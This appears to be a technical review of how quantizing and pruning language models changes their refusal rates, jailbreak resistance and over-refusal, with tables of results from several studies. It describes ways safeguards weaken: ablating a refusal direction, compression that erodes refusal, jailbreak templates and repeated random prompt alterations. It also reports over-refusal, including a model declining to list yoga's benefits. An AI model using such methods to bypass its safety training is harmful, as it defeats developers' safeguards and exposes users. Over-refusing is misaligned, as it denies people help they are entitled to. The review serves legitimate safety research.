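# How quantization and pruning change the safety behaviour of language models

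## How models are compressed and how refusal is measured

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Training sets its weights, the billions of numbers by which the network multiplies its inputs, and developers usually publish those weights as 16-bit numbers. Developers of chat models also train them to refuse harmful requests and test whether they do. People who run a model on a phone or a laptop usually run a compressed copy of the one that passed the test. The two main ways to compress a model are quantization, which stores the weights as rounded numbers with fewer bits, and pruning, which sets some weights to zero or removes whole parts of the network.

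*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) describes how a third party often makes the 4-bit copy with a single command and checks only that it is nearly as capable as the full-precision (16-bit) original, not whether it still refuses the same requests. Audits of 4-bit copies have reached different conclusions about whether they do. Part of the difficulty is that one model can yield dozens of 4-bit builds, each made with a different combination of method, setting and tool.

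### Memory and speed

A 16-bit weight takes two bytes, so 3 billion weights take about 6 GB. At an average of 4.5 bits per weight, they take about 1.7 GB (3 billion × 4.5 ÷ 8 bytes). *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes an on-device model with roughly 3 billion weights. A model with 7 billion weights needs over 14 GB at 16 bits, which is more than apps can use on most flagship phones, according to *Sustainability Is Not Linear* (2026). *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that by 2026, flagship phones from Samsung, Google and Motorola could run 4-bit models with up to about 4 billion weights. A phone can run a larger model by keeping most of the weights out of working memory. Simon's *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model* (2026) reports that Apple's larger on-device model now keeps 20 billion weights in flash storage and uses 1 to 4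 billion at a time.

Compression also makes a model faster. The device has to fetch the weights from memory again for each token it generates, and this takes longer than the arithmetic. The *quantize* documentation page for llama.cpp, a widely used open-source program that runs models on ordinary computers, lists speeds for the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1. The model generates about 29 tokens per second at 16 bits per weight and about 72 at 4.9 bits.

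### Rounding the weights

Quantization programs usually divide the weights into small groups, often of 32 or 64. For each group the program lays out a row of evenly spaced values and moves every weight to the nearest one. With *b* bits there are 2^b values to choose from, so 16 at 4 bits and only 4 at 2 bits. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Aware Quantization for LLM Safety*, write the operation as

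Q(x) = s · round((x − z) / s) + z

Here x is the original weight, s is the scale (the distance between neighbouring values) and z is the zero-point, which in this version is the value where the row starts. The row covers the whole group when z is the smallest weight and s is the range of the group's weights divided by 2^b − 1.

Take a group whose weights run from −0.30 to 0.45, a range of 0.75. At 4 bits there are 15 steps of 0.05. A weight of 0.12 lies 0.42 above the start, which is 8.4 steps. That rounds to 8, and the stored weight becomes −0.30 + 8 × 0.05 = 0.10. At 2 bits there are only 3 steps of 0.25, the same weight lies 1.68 steps up, and it becomes −0.30 + 2 × 0.25 = 0.20. The rounding error, the difference between the quantized weight and the original, is −0.02 in one case and +0.08 in the other. (Some texts use "zero-point" for an integer instead. Nagel, Amjad and colleagues (2021),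 in *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization*, define it that way so that a value of exactly zero stays zero.)

An unusually large weight stretches the range of its group and makes the quantization steps coarser for the other weights in it. Smaller groups limit this effect to fewer weights, but every group needs its own scale and zero-point. Storing these as two 16-bit numbers for every 64 weights adds half a bit per weight, so a "4-bit" build uses 4.5 bits per weight, or 5 with groups of 32.

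The simplest method, round-to-nearest, applies the formula to each weight separately and needs no data. Better methods also account for how the weights affect the model's computation. GPTQ (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) runs a small set of texts, called calibration data, through the model and aims to keep each layer's output close to the original. It rounds a layer's weights column by column, adjusting the remaining columns after each one to cancel part of the error. Compressing a model with 175 billion weights this way took about four hours on one graphics processor.

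AWQ is based on the observation that a few weights matter far more than the rest. In *AWQ*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023) rounded a 6.7-billion-weight model to 3 bits and measured its perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text. Rounding every weight to the nearest available value raised perplexity from 10.86 to 23.54. Keeping 1% of the weight channels at 16 bits lowered it to 11.39 when the researchers chose the channels with the largest activations, the intermediate values that flow through the network, but only to 22.37 when they chose the channels with the largest weights. Mixing 16-bit and 3-bit numbers is awkward for hardware, so AWQ instead multiplies the important channels by a factor before rounding and divides their inputs by the same factor. This keeps the product the same but reduces the rounding error in those channels. A factor of 2 gave a perplexity of 11.92.

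GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp, supports several rounding schemes, such as Q4_0 and Q4_K_M. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) explains their layouts. The older schemes store one scale, and sometimes a minimum, for each block of 32 weights. The "K" schemes group 256 weights into a super-block and save space by also rounding the scales and minimums of the smaller groups within it. According to Modular's *block_Q4_K* reference page, a super-block takes 144 bytes, of which 128 hold the weights themselves, so the format uses exactly 4.5 bits per weight. Q4_K_M uses more bits for some parts of the network, and llama.cpp's figure for the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 in this format is 4.89 bits per weight. llama.cpp can also use calibration data, as an "importance matrix", to determine which errors matter most.

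Compressed models keep their ordinary abilities fairly well. Kurt tested the instruction-tuned version of the same Llama model on five benchmarks, which cover mathematics, common sense, knowledge, instruction following and truthfulness but not refusal. The average score was 69.5 at 16 bits, 68.8 in the largest of three 3-bit formats and 65.5 in the smallest, where the score on school mathematics fell from 77.6 to 68.3.

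Round-to-nearest, GPTQ, AWQ and the GGUF schemes are all forms of post-training quantization, which compresses a finished model without retraining it. Quantization-aware training simulates the rounding during training so that the weights adapt to low precision. Nagel and colleagues find that it generally comes closer to the original model's accuracy at low bit widths, but it needs training data and far more computation. Meta used both approaches for the phone versions of Llama 3.2. Any further training can also change what a model refuses, so Chhabra and Khalili (2025) left quantization-aware training out of their experiments in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*.

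### Removing weights

Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero, regardless of their position. Sparsity is the share of weights that pruning has set to zero. These scattered zeros save memory or time only if the file format and the hardware can skip them. Structured pruning removes whole components, such as neurons or layers, which makes the network smaller right away. For example, llama.cpp has an option that deletes any layers the user lists. N:M sparsity is a compromise between the two. In the 2:4 version, at most two of every four consecutive weights can be nonzero, a pattern that some Nvidia chips can exploit.

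The oldest rule for choosing the weights is magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest. It works badly in large language models, where a few input features are about 100 times larger than the typical one. A small weight attached to such a feature can matter a great deal. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, therefore proposed a method called Wanda, which scores each weight by its size times the norm of its input (the square root of the summed squares of that input over the calibration data):

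score = |weight| × ‖input‖

Suppose a neuron has two weights, 0.1 and 0.4, whose inputs have norms of 20 and 1 over the calibration data. Magnitude pruning removes the 0.1 weight because it is smaller. Wanda multiplies each weight's magnitude by its input norm, which gives scores of 2.0 and 0.4, so it removes the 0.4 weight. The score is the amount the neuron's output would change over the calibration data if only that weight were removed, so removing the 0.4 weight changes the output a fifth as much as removing the 0.1 weight. Wanda compares weights only with others that feed the same neuron, and it does not adjust the remaining weights.

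Sun and colleagues measured the average accuracy of Llama-2-7B on seven tasks before and after pruning. At 50% sparsity, it fell from 59.7% to 56.2% with Wanda and to 51.1% with magnitude pruning. Under the stricter 2:4 pattern, it fell to 48.8% with Wanda and 45.6% with magnitude pruning. The 70-billion-weight version lost almost no accuracy with Wanda at 50% sparsity (67.1% to 67.0%), so larger models seem to have more weights that can be removed with little effect on accuracy.

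GPTQ, AWQ and Wanda all measure a weight's importance by its effect when the model processes calibration data, which is normally general text. For Wanda, Sun and colleagues used 128 passages from a collection of web pages. Such text presumably contains few refusals. If so, damage that mainly affects refusal would add little to the error these methods measure.

### Safety tuning and its measures

A model trained only to predict text will often answer a harmful request. Safety tuning, a later training stage, teaches it to refuse. Developers typically train the model on examples of good replies, then reward the kinds of reply that people prefer.

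The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. The attack success rate is the share that it fulfils, and it usually refers to jailbreaks, which are harmful requests disguised or altered to avoid refusal. Qi, Panda and colleagues use the term only for attacks in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) and call the figure for plain requests the harmfulness rate, while Chhabra and Khalili use "attack success" for both. An attack success rate of 10% can therefore describe a fairly robust or fairly unsafe model, depending on the requests.

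Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests. Researchers often measure it with XSTest, whose 250 safe prompts, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process, resemble unsafe ones. Some over-refusal is normal before any compression. At full precision, the three small chat models that Kaya tested refused between 17% and 26% of these prompts, fully or in part.

The simplest way to detect a refusal is to search the reply for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". This catches stock refusals, but it does not show whether the rest of the reply is harmful or coherent. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) therefore gives each reply two scores, one from a phrase list and one from Llama Guard 2, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. Other studies use a general-purpose language model to judge whether the reply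 did what the request asked. Models used as judges also make mistakes, especially when a length limit cuts off a reply just as it begins to comply.

A compressed copy with a lower attack success rate than its original may have become better at recognizing harmful requests, or it may have started to refuse more of everything. Only a test of over-refusal can separate these two explanations, and its harmless prompts have to resemble the attacks. Kaya found that a 4-bit build of Llama-3.2-3B fulfilled 10.3 percentage points fewer jailbreaks than the original, but also refused 5.7 points more of the harmless requests written in the same style. On XSTest's plainer prompts, the same build looked no different from its original.

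Compression can also break a model, which makes its safety scores misleading. When Wee and colleagues rounded the weights and activations of the chat version of Llama-2-7B to 4 bits with round-to-nearest, its perplexity rose from 7 to 868. A model that damaged can hardly write a usable answer to any prompt, harmful or not. A judge that assesses content will count its replies as failed attacks, making the model look very safe, while a phrase list will find no refusals in the same replies and count them as successful attacks, making it look very dangerous. Kaya's judge avoided this problem by using a separate label for incoherent replies. Where a study has no such label, readers need at least a measure of general ability alongside the safety figures.

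Rates can also hide changes that cancel out. If a copy newly complies with ten of 200 harmful requests and newly refuses ten others, its refusal rate stays the same, although the label has changed for 10% of the prompts. This share, called churn, matters to a user who relies on a particular request being refused, but it does not alone show that the copy has become more or less safe.

### Why refusal may be fragile

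Refusal depends heavily on the first few tokens of a reply. Qi and colleagues gave 330 harmful instructions to two chat models. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its replies, and the Gemma model opened with "I am unable" in 96.7%. They also tested base models from both families, which had no safety tuning. Base Llama-2-7B gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the instructions, but to only 2.1% when its reply already began with "I apologize, but I cannot". For the base Gemma model, the figure fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Ordinary training seems to already teach a model how to continue a refusal, so safety tuning mostly has to supply the opening. Tuned models were also much more likely to produce harmful content once a reply had begun to comply.

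If a model only slightly favours "I cannot" over "Sure" at the start of a reply, a small compression error can change its choice, and the rest of the reply will tend to follow. Training can reduce this weakness. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that changing the order of training examples made the suppression of unsafe text at tokens 20 to 100, well into the reply, 2.7 times stronger than standard preference training did.

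The other reason lies in the activations, which at each point in the network form a long list of numbers, or a position in a space with thousands of dimensions. Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction in this space largely controls refusal in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. Removing this direction made the models stop refusing harmful requests but otherwise left them working much as before. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests, and one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Several studies of compression use a refusal-ablated model, a copy without this direction, as an example of an unsafe model. The mechanism seems to survive compression. Chhabra and Khalili found that one direction still controlled refusal in every quantized or pruned copy of two Llama models that they examined.

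*Minionese* (2026) summarizes later research which found that families of directions can control refusal, and that a model represents the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. A compressed copy could therefore still represent a request as harmful but answer it anyway. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found that they correspond to distinct directions. Steering a model along any of these directions produced much the same trade-off, in which the model refused more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. If rounding pushes the activations along one of them, both refusal rates should rise or fall together.

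## Pruning that raises refusal and pruning that lowers it

An early experiment found that pruning strengthened refusal, which is surprising if refusal is fragile. In *Pruning for Protection*, Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024) used Wanda to prune three 7-billion-weight chat models: Llama-2-Chat, Vicuna 1.3 and Mistral Instruct v0.2. They removed 10%, 20% or 30% of the weights in the attention layers, which relate the tokens of a text to one another, and did no further training. They then created 2,250 prompts by inserting 225 harmful tasks into each of ten jailbreak templates, such as an instruction to play a forum user with no morals.

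Llama-2-Chat was the safest of the three before pruning and gained the most. Its refusal rate rose by an average of 8.5% across five categories of harm, and the gain peaked at 20% sparsity. At 30%, the model refused less often than the unpruned version. Vicuna improved moderately, while Mistral, the least safe of the three, hardly changed.

Broken replies do not explain the gain. A version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned on hand-labelled examples, classified each reply as refused, incomplete or correct, and the researchers counted incomplete replies as successful jailbreaks. A model that wrote nonsense would therefore have looked less safe. Llama-2-Chat also kept most of its abilities. At 20% sparsity, its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 48.3 to 47.5, and its score on school mathematics fell from 19.7 to 18.2. At 30%, the mathematics score was 15.5.

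Hasan and colleagues attribute the gain to regularization. They argue that pruning stops a model from following the details of its training data too closely, which helps it handle unusual prompts. In the pruned Llama model, the tokens of the harmful task attended more to each other and less to the surrounding template, and this measure also peaked at 20% sparsity. The pruned model had higher perplexity on the jailbreak templates than the original did, although its perplexity on ordinary text barely rose (6.9 to 7.2). These observations fit the explanation, but they are correlations in a single model.

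Two further tests provide little additional evidence. When the researchers put requests from AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, into the same templates, the original Llama model already refused 5,699 of 5,720 prompts, and the model at 20% sparsity refused 5,706. They also tried ten requests with GCG, an algorithm that searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply. It succeeded on four with the original model, none at 30% sparsity and four at 40%. The paper reports a p-value of 0.03 for the result at 30%, but Fisher's exact test, which suits samples this small, gives about 0.09.

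More importantly, the study did not measure over-refusal. A model that focuses on the harmful words in a prompt might also refuse a harmless question that contains them.

### Choosing what to remove

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, found that safety in the Llama-2-Chat models depends on about 3% of the weights. Removing the weights that mattered least for refusing harmful requests made the 7-billion-weight model slightly more resistant to attack, while its average accuracy on six ordinary tasks stayed above 50%, compared with 58% before pruning. Removing weights at random made the model noticeably less safe, and accuracy fell below 50% once 10% of the weights were gone.

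The improvement is small and the measurement is rough. Wei and colleagues tested 100 AdvBench requests and detected refusals with a phrase list. One of their two attacks added strings they had optimized against the original model, and these may stop working when the weights change. They ranked the weights by their importance for short refusal openings such as "I am sorry", so the pruned model keeps the weights that produce those openings. That could make it refuse more requests of every kind, and they did not test harmless requests either.

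If refusal depends on so few weights, one remedy is to spread it across more of them. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) describes a method that gradually prunes the safety-critical neurons and fine-tunes the model to refuse without them. Any gain from this method depends on the extra training as well as the pruning.

Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, removed weights that contribute more to a model's unsafe replies than to its safe ones. They pruned one component at a time and stopped once they had removed about 3% of all weights. Their main model was Mistral Instruct v0.2, which had hardly responded to ordinary Wanda pruning. Its refusal rate on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, rose from 55.7% to 93.2%. Four automated jailbreak methods had success rates of 46% to 54% before the pruning and 1% to 22% after it.

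Unlike the two 2024 papers, this one reports over-refusal. The researchers measured it with harmless JailbreakBench prompts that look adversarial, and a language model graded the quality of ordinary replies from 1 to 10. The table gives each figure before and after pruning.

| Model | Unsafe replies (%) | Harmless prompts refused (%) | Reply quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 22.8 → 1.2 | 22.7 → 46.0 | 8.07 → 7.13 |
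| Mistral-7B, 8-bit build | 20.7 → 3.8 | 21.0 → 41.0 | 8.13 → 7.13 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 24.2 → 4.3 | 17.7 → 25.3 | 8.78 → 7.67 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.8 → 3.8 | 16.3 → 24.3 | 8.90 → 8.06 |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 8.0 → 0.7 | 40.2 → 43.0 | 7.40 → 6.97 |
| Gemma-7B | 5.7 → 1.0 | 42.5 → 65.0 | 7.35 → 6.48 |
| Llama-3-8B, retuned | 20.2 → 3.7 | 43.0 → 24.3 | 8.61 → 7.13 |

Over-refusal rose in six of the seven cases and roughly doubled in Mistral-7B, so much of that model's higher refusal rate reflects a greater tendency to refuse in general. The HarmBench results support this, since refusals rose by 37.5 percentage points but unsafe replies fell by only 21.6. The other 16 points came from replies that had been neither refusals nor unsafe.

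The Llama-3 model, whose safety had been damaged by an earlier round of fine-tuning, is the exception. After pruning, it gave fewer unsafe replies and refused fewer harmless prompts, but its reply quality fell the most, by almost 1.5 points. Qwen had the best result, with a large relative drop in unsafe replies and little extra over-refusal.

The classifier Llama Guard 4 labelled the unsafe replies that guided the pruning and also graded the results, with a list of refusal phrases as a check. The pruned models may therefore have become better specifically at avoiding what Llama Guard flags. Si and colleagues did compare its labels with those of GPT-5-mini, and the two models agreed on 84% of replies.

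### Pruning for size

These safety gains came from removing a modest share of the weights, but pruning meant to shrink a model has to remove far more. In *Decoding Compressed Trust*, Hong, Duan and colleagues (2024) compared this heavier pruning with quantization at the same nominal size. They halved each of three 13-billion-weight models (Llama-2, Llama-2-Chat and Vicuna) both by quantizing it to 8 bits and by pruning it to the 2:4 pattern. They then scored the compressed copies from 0 to 100 on eight aspects of trustworthiness, including toxicity, privacy, fairness and ethics.

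For Llama-2-Chat, 8-bit quantization changed no score by more than 2.6 points. The model lost 31.7 points on toxicity, 31.8 on ethics and 17.9 on MMLU when pruned with Wanda. Pruning with SparseGPT, which adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the removed ones, led to smaller losses of 10.2, 14.8 and 13.3 points. In Vicuna, Wanda raised the ethics score by 22.3 points and lowered the score for avoiding stereotypes by 38.

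Hong and colleagues also quantized Llama-2-Chat to 4 and 3 bits. At 4 bits, which takes about half the memory of the 2:4 copies, no score fell by more than 5 points. The ethics score rose from 54.1 to 76.3 with GPTQ and to 62.8 with AWQ. At 3 bits, the GPTQ copy lost about 50 points on toxicity but only about 8 on MMLU. It answered 80% of the toxicity prompts, where the less compressed versions had answered between 10% and 60%, and it did not follow the instruction to avoid toxic content. With AWQ, the largest loss at 3 bits was about 10 points, on fairness.

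The study counts any reply outside the expected options as a refusal, including a confused one, and most of its tasks are classification, so none of these scores is a refusal rate in the usual sense. The study shows that 2:4 pruning damages a model more than 8-bit or 4-bit quantization does, but it does not show how often the pruned models would fulfil a harmful request or refuse a harmless one.

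Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) report both figures for five newer chat models in *Fewer Weights, More Problems*. They gave each model 300 harmful requests and used GPT-4.1-mini to judge the replies. The table shows the percentage of requests the models fulfilled after pruning with Wanda.

| Model | Original | 20% sparsity | 50% sparsity | 2:4 pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.7 | 9.3 | 22.0 | 29.0 |
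| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 6.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.3 | 6.7 | 16.3 | 29.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 43.7 | 43.3 | 53.3 | 70.0 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 3.0 | 2.3 | 3.7 | 21.7 |

At 20% sparsity, the differences are too small to distinguish from chance. These results do not directly contradict the gain in Llama-2-Chat, because that experiment used jailbreak templates and pruned only the attention layers, which had worked better than pruning every layer. But they provide no evidence that light pruning generally makes models safer.

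Egashira and colleagues found that under the 2:4 pattern, all five models became less safe, fulfilling more harmful requests, and also refused more harmless questions (Qwen's refusal rate on these rose from 0.4% to 4.1%, for example). The models' average scores on five benchmarks fell from a range of 58–71 to 22–48.

When the researchers removed half of Qwen's weights by magnitude, the share of harmful requests it fulfilled fell from 7.7% to 5.7%. The pruned model looked safer because it could no longer do much, scoring zero on both programming and school mathematics.

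Chhabra and Khalili offer a reason why pruning does more harm than quantization. Pruning changed where in the network the refusal direction came from, and the new direction was very different from the original, whereas quantization left the source in the same place. Safety fell alongside this shift, but that does not establish that the shift caused the loss.

### Refusals lost and refusals gained

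Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) also tested magnitude pruning at low sparsity in *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*, a study of models for phones and other local devices. They gave 100 plain harmful requests to six chat models with 1 to 8 billion weights, and compared each original with copies pruned to 10% and 20% sparsity and copies quantized to 8 and 4 bits. The 4-bit format was NF4, which spaces its 16 values unevenly to suit the typical distribution of weights.

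The researchers conclude that compression systematically degrades safety. Their main evidence is an "erosion" rate, the share of requests that the original model refused but the compressed copy did not. Llama-3.2-1B lost 9 refusals at 10% sparsity and 14 at 20%, but Gemma-2-2B, also a small model, lost none at 10% and 2 at 20%.

Erosion counts label changes in only one direction. The paper also reports churn, the total number of labels that changed. If both figures are shares of all 100 prompts, as the whole-number percentages suggest, subtracting erosion from churn gives the refusals that each copy gained.

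| Model | 4-bit: lost / gained | 10% sparsity: lost / gained | 20% sparsity: lost / gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 5 / 16 | 9 / 11 | 14 / 10 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 4 / 1 | 0 / 3 | 2 / 4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 10 / 12 | 9 / 9 | 10 / 12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 / 4 | 2 / 2 | 7 / 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 / 4 | 1 / 3 | 4 / 7 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 9 / 9 | 7 / 7 | 7 / 5 |

Across the six models, 20% sparsity removed 44 refusals and added 40, while the 4-bit builds lost 34 and gained 46. The largest net loss in the table is 5 refusals per 100 requests, for Qwen at 20% sparsity. Churn was high, up to 24% in Llama-3.2-1B, but there was little overall movement towards complying or refusing.

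Even the churn between refusing and answering is uncertain, because Li and colleagues cut off replies at 64 tokens and counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any of nine terms, including "illegal", "dangerous" and "harmful". An answer with a warning added would count as a refusal, so a small change of wording could flip the label. They did not test harmless requests or general ability, so there is no way to tell whether a new refusal reflects caution or damage to the model.

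They also suggest that compression affects larger models less. The two Llama models fit that pattern, but at 4 bits the label changed on 18 prompts for Mistral-7B and on only 5 for Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model.

### Whether light pruning saves memory

Light unstructured pruning saves no memory in an ordinary file format, which stores the scattered zeros in full. A format that skips the zeros has to record their positions. With one marker bit per weight, a 16-bit model at 20% sparsity would need 0.8 × 16 + 1 = 13.8 bits per weight, a saving of 14%. At 10% sparsity the saving would be 4%. A model already quantized to 4 bits would need 0.8 × 4 + 1 = 4.2 bits per weight at 20% sparsity, making it slightly larger than the unpruned model.

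The safety gain in Llama-2-Chat came with an even smaller reduction in size. Attention layers hold about a third of that model's weights, so 20% sparsity there removes only about 6% of the total. Hong and colleagues make the same objection to the experiment, noting that unstructured pruning does not suit the hardware and does not really improve efficiency. The targeted pruning of Mistral-7B did not make the model noticeably faster either. In both cases pruning serves to edit the model's behaviour, and a user who wants a smaller model still has to compress it by other means.

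The 2:4 pattern saves memory on chips and software that support it. Recording the positions of the surviving weights takes about one bit per original weight, so a 16-bit model shrinks to about 9 bits per original weight. That is still twice the size of a typical 4-bit build, and the pruned model loses much more safety than the quantized one. Quantization also generally preserves accuracy better. *Pruning vs Quantization* (2023) found that unstructured pruning did better only in rare cases, at compression equivalent to 2 or 3 bits per weight. People seldom compress models that far because both methods do too much damage.

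Removing entire layers saves memory on any device. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026) tested this on several families of small models. Refusal of unsafe prompts fell in every one, from 66–97% before pruning to 29–51% after pruning but before any retraining. The refusal detector agreed with a human reader on 92% of 240 replies. A high refusal rate is a poor target by itself because it can come with over-refusal. Before pruning, the study's Qwen model refused 97% of the unsafe prompts but also 51% of the harmless ones.

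## A human-rated test of 4-bit and 2-bit Llama and Mistral

Studies from 2024 reached different conclusions about whether quantization makes a model easier to attack. *Fine-Tuning, Quantization, and LLMs* (Kumar and colleagues, 2024) found that fine-tuning generally raised the attack success rate but that quantization had no consistent effect. *HarmLevelBench* (Belkhiter, Zizzo and Maffeis, 2024) found that copies of Vicuna-13B quantized with AWQ and GPTQ were better at resisting transferred attacks, which are optimized against a different model, but could be more vulnerable to direct ones. The better resistance may reflect only the changed weights, not greater safety. *Stochastic Monkeys at Play* (2024), which included quantized models, found that trying 25 random alterations of a prompt made it much easier to get past a model's safety tuning. Testing each prompt only once will therefore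 miss some of what a persistent user could obtain.

These studies relied on automated scoring. In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability of Large Language Models*, Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) also had people read the answers.

### The questions and the raters

The researchers built their question set, OpenSafetyMini, from XSafety, a benchmark with 200 prompts for each of 14 kinds of risk in each of ten languages. They asked GPT-4o to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely it would be to deflect or refuse each prompt on moral grounds. They dropped every prompt that scored below 50, then removed by hand those that GPT-4o had wrongly marked as unsafe, which left 1,067 questions.

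Only questions that GPT-4o flagged as sensitive reached the human check, so the set favours dangers that a language model can already detect. The researchers acknowledge that this may have excluded some useful questions. The set also contains no harmless questions for measuring over-refusal.

The test uses a broad definition of "unsafe", with separate criteria for each kind of risk. An answer can fail by insulting the user or by recommending that they put all their money into one stock. A model can also pass without refusing, by giving a sensible answer to a delicate question. The results are therefore shares of safe answers, not refusal rates.

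Five people labelled each of 4,268 answers from four models, some of them quantized, as safe, unsafe, ambiguous or an error. The majority label was final. Ties went to whichever tied label came first in the order unsafe, ambiguous, safe, error. A garbled answer tied between "unsafe" and "error" therefore counted as unsafe, which may slightly inflate the share of unsafe answers from a badly damaged model.

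A language model rated the answers from the other builds. It first checked whether each answer was coherent, on topic and free of repetition, and labelled it an error if it failed any check. It then applied the safety criteria to the remaining answers. Its labels were correct for 92% of the answers on which the human raters agreed. Those answers are presumably easier to rate, so its accuracy across all answers is probably lower.

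### Four methods at 4 and 2 bits

The first version of the paper covers the chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B (v0.2) and four post-training methods:

- AWQ rescales the most important weight channels before rounding.
- QUIK extends GPTQ by keeping the most sensitive weights at 16 bits and rounding the activations to 8 bits while the model runs.
- QUIP# multiplies each weight matrix by other matrices that even out unusually large weights, and reverses this step when the model runs.
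- AQLM replaces short runs of weights, typically 4 or 8 at a time, with entries from a learned list called a codebook.

The researchers made 4-bit versions of each model with AWQ, QUIK and QUIP#, and 2-bit versions with QUIP# and AQLM. The 4-bit versions differ slightly in size because QUIK keeps some weights at 16 bits, so it averages more than 4 bits per weight.

The original Llama answered 93.1% of 1,067 questions safely. Its 4-bit builds answered 93.3% safely with QUIK, 89.5% with AWQ and 84.4% with QUIP#. Compared with the original, that is about 2 more safe answers with QUIK, 38 fewer with AWQ and 93 fewer with QUIP#. The QUIK difference could easily be due to chance, but the choice of questions would be unlikely to produce the other two by chance.

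For Mistral, the ranking of QUIK and AWQ reversed, with AWQ preserving safety best and QUIK doing badly. Whether a method is safe at 4 bits therefore seems to depend on the model. It may also depend on the build, since the researchers report only one result per method and model. An AWQ build of Llama with different calibration data or group size might not lose the same 3.6 points.

Errors by the language-model judge add to the uncertainty. The judge mislabels 8% of even the clearer answers, an error rate larger than the gap between the original Llama and its AWQ build. The comparison still holds if the errors affect all builds equally, but it is less reliable if the judge has more trouble with the odd phrasing of a damaged model.

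Models quantized to 2 bits lost less safety with AQLM than with QUIP#. Kharinaev and colleagues conclude that vector quantization, which rounds several weights together as AQLM does, is the safest choice at 2 bits, but one method is weak evidence for a whole family. They also write in one passage of their discussion that low precision harms Llama more, and in another that it harms Mistral more.

### Unsafe answers and garbled ones

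The human ratings distinguish a model that has become less safe from one that has become less coherent. With 2-bit QUIP#, the share of unsafe answers rose from 7.4% to 13.5%, and the share of errors from 0.7% to 6.3%.

The unsafe and error shares together grew by 11.7 percentage points, with errors accounting for almost half the increase. A test with only two labels would have shown a safety loss of about 6 points if it counted garbled answers as safe, or about 12 if it counted them as unsafe. Even with errors excluded, the unsafe share of the remaining answers nearly doubled, from 7.5% to 14.4%.

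The 4-bit losses matter more in practice than these 2-bit figures, because few people would choose to run a model that garbles one answer in sixteen.

### What a multiple-choice test misses

Kharinaev and colleagues also gave the models SafetyBench, a set of 11,435 multiple-choice questions about safety, with five solved examples before each question. The 4-bit versions of both Llama and Mistral scored higher on average than the originals, which would suggest that 4-bit quantization makes models slightly safer.

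The results for a refusal-ablated copy of Llama are a reason to doubt this. The copy scored 73.9 on SafetyBench, the same as the original, and did noticeably better on questions about illegal activities. But when the models wrote their own answers, it gave far more unsafe ones than the original and had the lowest safety score of any Llama version, including the 2-bit builds.

The likely reason is that SafetyBench tests whether a model can identify the safe option. Removing the refusal direction leaves that ability largely intact but stops the model from refusing harmful requests. A compressed copy could therefore lose much of its tendency to refuse without scoring lower on such a test.

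SafetyBench can still detect damage to a model's safety knowledge. At 2 bits, Llama's score fell considerably and Mistral's fell only a little. But a stable or rising score is weak evidence that a quantized model still refuses harmful requests. This also applies to Wee and colleagues' SafetyBench results for alignment-aware quantization.

The original XSafety prompts were better than the multiple-choice questions but less sensitive than the filtered set. The refusal-ablated Llama was still the least safe version on them, though by a smaller margin, and the original Llama and Mistral appeared almost equally safe. On OpenSafetyMini, Mistral was clearly less safe than Llama even before quantization.

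### Factual answers

The researchers also tested general ability with HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents. The models received the relevant information with each question. The table shows two measures from the first version of the paper: the percentage of replies that contained the correct answer, and AlignScore, another model's rating of factual consistency from 0 to 1.

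| Build | Llama: correct (%) | Llama: AlignScore | Mistral: correct (%) | Mistral: AlignScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.4 | 0.588 | 71.8 | 0.549 |
| 4-bit AWQ | 67.2 | 0.599 | 70.8 | 0.555 |
| 4-bit QUIK | 65.5 | 0.550 | 51.9 | 0.537 |
| 4-bit QUIP# | 66.6 | 0.564 | 69.8 | 0.540 |
| 2-bit QUIP# | 61.7 | 0.511 | 68.6 | 0.543 |
| 2-bit AQLM | 65.3 | 0.547 | 67.9 | 0.560 |
| Refusal-ablated | 58.7 | 0.444 | not tested | not tested |

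Of the three methods used to quantize Llama to 4 bits, AWQ kept the most factual accuracy but lost 3.6 points of safety. QUIK lost no safety but had the lowest accuracy. Choosing between them on accuracy alone would have meant picking the less safe model.

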